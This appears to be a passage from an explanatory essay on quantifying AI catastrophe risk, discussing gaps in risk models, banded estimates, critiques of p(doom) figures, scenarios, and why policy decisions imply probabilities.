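These tests can find contradictions, but an estimate can pass all of them and still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list what AI risk modelling still lacks. The list prominently includes ways to check a model against reality and ways to keep track of its assumptions, which may stop being true as AI changes.

They also note that most work on AI catastrophes describes scenarios without a systematic way to assign them probabilities or compare their importance. Disagreements about how a scenario would unfold are usually described in words and not quantified. This is little help to a regulator deciding which of two dangers to tackle first.

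A method by Wisakanto and colleagues reports risk in broad bands and requires assessors to document their assumptions and uncertainties. Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than a precise figure like 12.8%, but they are only a partial remedy, since somebody still has to decide which band a risk belongs in.

Some of the gaps are institutional. A company that builds its own risk model has a stake in the result, and outsiders may not have the information to check it. Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluation, disclosure at different levels of detail for different audiences, and institutions that keep risk models up to date. The reactor study is a good argument for independent evaluation, because it took an outside group to establish that the published uncertainty was too small.

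### Whether to state a number at all

Some critics would rather not use an overall risk estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have no suitable past cases to start from. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are possible comparisons, but none shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

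Harford asks what people want a p(doom) figure for. People can make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and he suspects that swapping these figures is a poor way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI. He also points out that the usual way to hold forecasters to account, setting a deadline and seeing what happens, doesn't work well when the prediction is that everyone will die.

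Even an accurate forecast may leave out what matters. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Harford thinks the company should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

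Scenarios are more useful than a bare p(doom), because a government that knows only that the risk is 10% doesn't know what to do about it. They have less of an advantage over an estimate broken down into parts, because that also requires describing how the catastrophe would happen before anyone can put numbers on it. A weakness of scenarios is that spelling out a possibility makes people think it more likely, as experiments on lists of causes show.

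The best reply to the critics is that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. On cost alone, the rule is worth having if that chance is above 2%. A minister who rejects it because the risk is too speculative to quantify is acting as if the chance were below 2%, or else doubts that the rule would work. The minister may be right, but stating the reason would let other people challenge it.

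This also means the estimate doesn't need to be as precise. Two advisers who put the risk at 5% and 30% should both support the rule, even if they can't agree on whose estimate is closer.
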